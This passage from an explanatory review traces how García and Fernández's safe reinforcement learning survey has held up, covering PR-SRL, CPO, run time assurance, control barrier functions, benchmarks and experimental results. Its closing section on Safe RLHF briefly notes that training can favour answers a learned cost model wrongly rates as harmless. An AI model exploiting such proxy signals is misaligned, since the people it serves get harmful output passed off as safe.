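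They conclude that the algorithm can completely avoid failures during learning, but say that their method of choosing its settings can't guarantee this. They took σ from the earlier PI-SRL experiments, where some of the runs used to find the most rewarding value ended in crashes. The 2019 results therefore show that gradual advice can prevent crashes at a good σ, but not that a designer could have found that σ without crashes.

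The method also needs a safe teacher. When García and Fernández used a teacher that crashed occasionally, PR-SRL still learned a near-optimal policy, with some crashes but far fewer than PI-SRL. With a teacher that crashed constantly, both algorithms ended up performing far worse. In practice the teacher has to be a program, because the agent may need advice every few seconds for hours.

Finally, both algorithms assume that the task is smooth, meaning that similar actions in similar states have similar effects and that nearby states have similar best actions. Learning from near misses relies on a similar assumption, so having a teacher doesn't remove the need for it. Both algorithms also require a meaningful measure of distance between states. A helicopter's state, for example, combines positions, speeds and angles, and changing the units of one of them changes which states count as close.

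### A real robot, and later work

Both papers left tests on real machines to future work. In *Teaching a humanoid robot to walk faster through Safe Reinforcement Learning*, García and Shafie (2020) tested PR-SRL on a NAO, a small humanoid robot. The baseline policy was a set of walking parameters that worked but was slow. The robot learned to walk faster than this baseline, and did so much more quickly and with fewer falls than with the competing algorithms. This is the best evidence that the approach works outside a simulator, although the robot still fell sometimes and so did not match the perfect record of the simulations.

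García has since worked on dangers that don't come from exploration. dblp lists papers with various co-authors on learning policies for attacking RL agents (2020), disturbing agents with corrupted rewards (2021), an "instance-based" defence against attacks (2022), measuring uncertainty in offline RL (2023), and detecting attacks by clustering (2024). "Instance-based" methods usually compare new inputs with stored examples, as PI-SRL does with its case base. In offline RL, the agent learns from recorded data without exploring, and uncertainty tends to be greatest where the data are sparse. Both topics would fit the idea that unfamiliar situations are risky, but the titles alone don't show that García used it again.

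## How the survey's classification and advice have held up

### Who used the survey, and how

Researchers were still citing the survey in November 2026, in papers including *Algorithm Distillation for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning*, *Safety-Focused Reinforcement Learning Using Risk-Sensitive Coupled Control* and *Cone-Constrained Safe Policy Learning With Finite-Step Improvement Guarantees*. Citations alone are weak evidence that its classification and advice have held up, since a paper can cite a survey only as background.

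*Constrained Policy Optimization* (Achiam, Held and colleagues, 2017) introduces CPO, an algorithm for training neural networks under constraints, and mentions the survey in one sentence as a comprehensive overview. The paper takes its formulation from Eitan Altman's 1999 book on constrained MDPs, in which unsafe behaviour has a cost and the expected total cost must stay below a limit.

García and Fernández favoured constraints for risky tasks, but warned that many constrained problems were computationally intractable, which made it hard to design algorithms for large tasks. CPO went a long way towards solving this. At each update it looks for a policy with a higher estimated reward whose estimated cost is still below the limit d. It also keeps the new policy within a small distance δ of the old one, because the estimates come from the old policy's experience and become unreliable further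 away. With this restriction, the true cost of the new policy is at most

d + √(2δ) γε / (1 − γ)²

Here ε measures how much the expected cost can change, in the worst state, if the agent takes one action from the new policy and then goes back to the old one. With γ = 0.99 and δ = 0.01, the second term is about 1,400ε. If each unsafe step costs 1, the discounted total can never exceed 100, so the guarantee rules nothing out once ε passes about 0.07. In practice CPO did better than the guarantee, enforcing the constraints on simulated walking robots while training networks with thousands of parameters.

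Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues (2025) report in *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* that constraints are now the prevalent way to formalise safe RL. García and Fernández therefore identified the right approach, but CPO draws on Altman's work, which suggests that the field would probably have adopted constraints without their survey.

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), a research agenda that covers safe exploration among other problems, relies on the survey more heavily. It refers readers to the survey and one other review instead of reviewing the literature itself, and it calls the survey "thorough and up-to-date" on methods that change the optimisation criterion. But it lists six approaches side by side instead of adopting the survey's two branches: risk-sensitive criteria, demonstrations, exploring in simulation, exploring within safe bounds, oversight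 by a trusted policy and oversight by a person. Most have a counterpart in the survey, but exploring in simulation has no group of its own there.

Later reviews tend to summarise the survey's split but organise their own material differently. Kushwaha and colleagues do this, as does *A Review On Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Lyapunov and Barrier Functions* (2025), which describes the survey as the earliest in the field.

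### Later classifications

*Safe Learning and Optimization Techniques* (Kim, Allmendinger and López-Ibáñez, 2021) starts from the survey and adds newer algorithms and neighbouring fields, including active learning, where an algorithm chooses which data to collect, and the optimisation of expensive experiments. Searching for the best settings of a laboratory instrument, for example, may involve no sequence of states and no policy, but a bad setting can still break the instrument.

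Kim and colleagues also separate feasibility from safety. An infeasible design is useless but does no serious harm when tested, whereas an unsafe one can destroy equipment or kill someone. Each problem in their scheme has a budget of failures, often zero, and the algorithm has failed once it uses up the budget. The 2015 taxonomy does not account for the number of tolerable failures, which an engineer would want to know before choosing a method.

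Hamilton, Dunlap and colleagues (2022) keep the survey's two branches in *Ablation Study of How Run Time Assurance Impacts the Training and Performance*, but rename them *reward shaping* and *safe exploration*. Both terms are narrower than the survey's, though the paper describes them as more general. Reward shaping doesn't cover a worst-case criterion, for example, which changes how the agent weighs the possible returns but not the rewards themselves. Hamilton and colleagues also expect safe exploration to keep the agent completely safe throughout training, which would exclude much of the survey's second branch, including García and Fernández's own PI-SRL at its high-risk setting.

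Hamilton and colleagues add a third category, adversarial training, in which a search finds situations where an agent behaves unsafely and the agent then learns from them. This category does not fit easily into the original scheme, because the agent's goal need not change and the designer deliberately looks for dangerous behaviour, which most methods in the exploration branch try to avoid.

Gu, Yang and colleagues (2022) organise *A Review of Safe Reinforcement Learning* around five questions: how to find a safe policy, how much data this takes, what applications exist, which benchmarks allow a fair test, and what challenges remain. Only the first is about kinds of method, so the questions aren't really an alternative to the 2015 survey's taxonomy. The second is probably the most useful addition, because two methods in the same group can need very different amounts of experience, and on a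 real machine more experience means more chances of an accident.

Kushwaha and colleagues concentrate on constraints, and distinguish limits on the expected total cost from limits that must hold at every step, such as the maximum torque on a robot's joint. The survey groups all constraints together, but its objection that they don't prevent short-term disasters applies only to limits on the expected total cost. Kushwaha and colleagues also cover tasks with several agents. Two drones can collide even if each follows a policy that would be safe without the other, and the 2015 taxonomy has no category for this danger.

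By 2026 the survey's split was no longer the obvious way to teach safe RL. The safe RL chapter of the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) organizes the field by mechanism, including sections on constrained MDPs, CPO, and shields that block unsafe actions. Risk-sensitive methods, a large part of the survey's first branch, share one of the chapter's 19 headings with two other topics.

### What became of the advice

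García and Fernández wanted measures of risk that would work in any dangerous task. They thought one promising basis was how well the agent knows a state. A designer could measure this by the state's distance from familiar states, as they did themselves, or by how often the agent has learned something new there.

Kim and colleagues describe a more careful version of the distance rule, which many later algorithms use. It needs a safety function, such as a helicopter's height above the ground, and a threshold h that the function must not fall below. It also needs a constant L that limits how quickly the function can change with distance. If tests show that the function is at least l(x′) at some point x′, then another point x is safe as long as

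l(x′) − L·d(x′, x) ≥ h

where d is the distance between the two points. Suppose the helicopter must stay above 2 metres, and its height changes by at most 4 metres per unit of distance between control settings. If one setting kept it at 10 metres or more, every setting within 2 units is safe. If another kept it at only 3 metres, the rule clears only settings within 0.25 units.

PI-SRL uses the same fixed distance in both cases, which is a problem when familiar states lie right beside an obstacle, as they did in the car-parking task. The newer rule applies to any task with a suitable safety function and a known L. But L again comes from outside knowledge, and if the designer sets it too low, the rule will accept unsafe settings.

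García and Fernández also wanted agents to detect danger automatically and early enough to react, without depending on a human teacher's changeable judgement. *Run time assurance* (RTA), which Hamilton and colleagues studied, does this by checking each action the agent proposes and replacing it if it is unsafe. In one of their tasks, the agent must keep a pendulum within 1 radian of upright. The RTA system simulates the proposed action, followed by up to 100 steps under a simple backup controller. If the pendulum would leave the safe range, the backup controller takes over immediately. García and Fernández's PR-SRL calls its teacher according to how unfamiliar the current state is. RTA instead checks whether the backup controller could still rescue the agent, which is a more direct test of whether to intervene.

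However, designers have to supply a backup controller, a definition of safety for each task and, for this type of RTA, a model of the task. Once the system exists, it detects danger automatically, but in 2022 Hamilton and colleagues knew of only three environments that came with one.

The survey's advice on models has had mixed success. García and Fernández called learned models a key ingredient of progress because an agent with a model can predict what an action will do before taking it. Most of the methods they reviewed did not use a model. Researchers have since developed several that do, such as SafeDreamer, which *Utility-Constrained Policy Optimization* (2026) cites. Gu and colleagues say that model-based methods usually learn more efficiently, but that accurate models are hard to build. Many prominent methods, including CPO, still don't use a model.

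In robotics, the more common solution has been to train in a hand-built simulator. García and Fernández distrusted policies learned this way, but engineers can reduce the problem by varying the simulated physics at random, so the policy can't rely on one version. In *CBF-RL*, Yang, Werner and colleagues (2025) trained a humanoid robot this way. Without further training, the real robot climbed stairs 30 centimetres high, which a policy trained without their safety method could not do. A robot that makes its mistakes in simulation has much less need to explore safely. For tasks that engineers can simulate well, this weakens one of the survey's main practical arguments.

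García and Fernández described how differing notions of risk stood in the way of a common benchmark. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* nevertheless proposed a suite of environments with conceptually different pitfalls, so that agents couldn't overfit to one kind of catastrophe. OpenAI's Safety Gym, released in 2019, made comparison possible mainly by using a single notion of risk. Its simulated robots carry out tasks such as moving to a goal, while a cost signal, separate from the reward, records contact with hazards. *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) cites the paper that introduced Safety Gym, and several other recent papers cite a successor, Safety Gymnasium. These benchmarks suit constrained methods well but are less suitable for judging methods that aim to reduce variance or improve the worst case, so the original difficulty remains.

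A shared benchmark also doesn't guarantee a fair comparison. When Hamilton and colleagues tried to replicate published studies with the original code, they found that some researchers had tuned only their own method, or had started it from easier positions than the competing methods. Almost all the claimed improvements disappeared once Hamilton's team corrected for such differences.

### Methods that use both branches

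García and Fernández's other main request was for methods that handle immediate and long-term risk together. They suggested combining Geibel and Wysotzki's criterion with a teacher who takes over in unfamiliar states, protecting the agent until it has learned to estimate the risk for itself. Such a method would change both the criterion and the exploration, so it wouldn't fit neatly into their taxonomy.

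Yang and colleagues' CBF-RL is a method of this general kind. It uses a *control barrier function* h, which is positive when the robot is safe. For example, h might be the gap between the robot and the nearest obstacle. During training, a filter allows a velocity v only if

∇h · v ≥ −αh

which means that h can't shrink faster than α times its current value. With α = 1 per second, a robot 2 metres from an obstacle may approach it at up to 2 metres per second, but at half a metre it may approach at only 0.5. If the agent proposes a velocity that breaks the rule, the filter substitutes the closest one that satisfies it. The agent also loses reward for the proposal, and loses more if the filter had to make a larger correction.

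The filter belongs in the exploration branch because it changes what the agent tries. The penalty changes the criterion the agent maximises, so García and Fernández's convention would put the whole method in the first branch, but that label would leave out the filter. Barrier functions can also fit entirely within the first branch. *End-to-End Humanoid Robot Safe and Comfortable Locomotion Policy* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) treats violations of a similar condition as a cost and trains a humanoid robot under a constraint on that cost, without filtering its actions.

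A taxonomy can be useful even if its categories overlap, and Hamilton and colleagues' experiments give a good reason to think that this one is. They trained 880 agents, with 10 random seeds for each setup, and tested filters and penalties both separately and together. In one task, a small spacecraft has to dock with another while obeying a speed limit that falls as it approaches. These are the results for one learning algorithm and one type of filter, with the filter switched off after training:

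| Safety measures during training | Successful dockings | Steps with a safety violation, per attempt |
|---|---|---|
| None | 47% | 132 |
| Penalty only | 68% | 1.1 |
| Filter only | 83% | 155 |
| Filter and penalty | 89% | 1.2 |

The filter kept the agent safe during training, but the agent didn't learn to obey the limits and broke them on about two-thirds of its steps without the filter. The penalty produced a policy that almost always obeyed the limits, but it couldn't prevent violations during training.

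Yang and colleagues found something similar in a simulated navigation task. Agents trained with only the filter succeeded in 98.8% of tests with the filter on, but in 38.7% with it off. Agents trained with no safety measures succeeded in 51.4%. Without a filter, agents trained with only the penalty succeeded in 91.9% of tests and those trained with both in 92.7%, a difference too small to mean much in 1,000 tests. The difference was larger when the robot's motion was randomly disturbed, with success rates of 87.6% for the penalty alone and 91.7% for both.

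Agents don't always learn to depend on a filter. In Hamilton and colleagues' pendulum task, most of the filtered agents did just as well without it, and in the docking tasks the outcome varied with the random seed. The other learning algorithm they tested hardly ever docked under any setup, probably because the rewards had been chosen for the first one. Even so, the results show that changing the criterion and changing the exploration can have very different effects.

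It therefore seems best to use the two branches to ask of any method whether it changes what the agent maximises and whether it limits what the agent tries. CBF-RL does both, so an engineer has reason to check how the policy behaves with the filter off as well as how safe the training was.

### Constraints on language models

Researchers have also applied constrained RL to language models, which are very different from the survey's examples. In Safe RLHF, which Dai and colleagues published in 2023, people judge a model's answers separately for helpfulness and harmlessness. One learned model predicts helpfulness, which serves as the reward, and another predicts harm, which serves as the cost. Training maximises the expected reward while keeping the expected cost below a limit. This is a constrained criterion, so it fits the survey's first branch.

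The dangers are different, however. A harmful answer is harder to recognise than a helicopter crash, because the damage may come much later, when a reader uses the answer, and people may disagree about whether it is harmful. It also doesn't end the conversation the way a crash ends a flight.

The cost model in Safe RLHF only predicts human judgements, so training may favour answers that it wrongly rates as harmless. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* describes the general problem that the easily available signals used in training don't perfectly track what people care about. A constraint keeps the predicted cost low but can't correct errors in the prediction. Exploration is usually less dangerous for a language model than for a robot, because a harmful answer does little damage if nobody outside the training process sees it. Kushwaha and colleagues treat specifying the right reward as complementary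 to safe RL, and suggest combining learned rewards with safety constraints.
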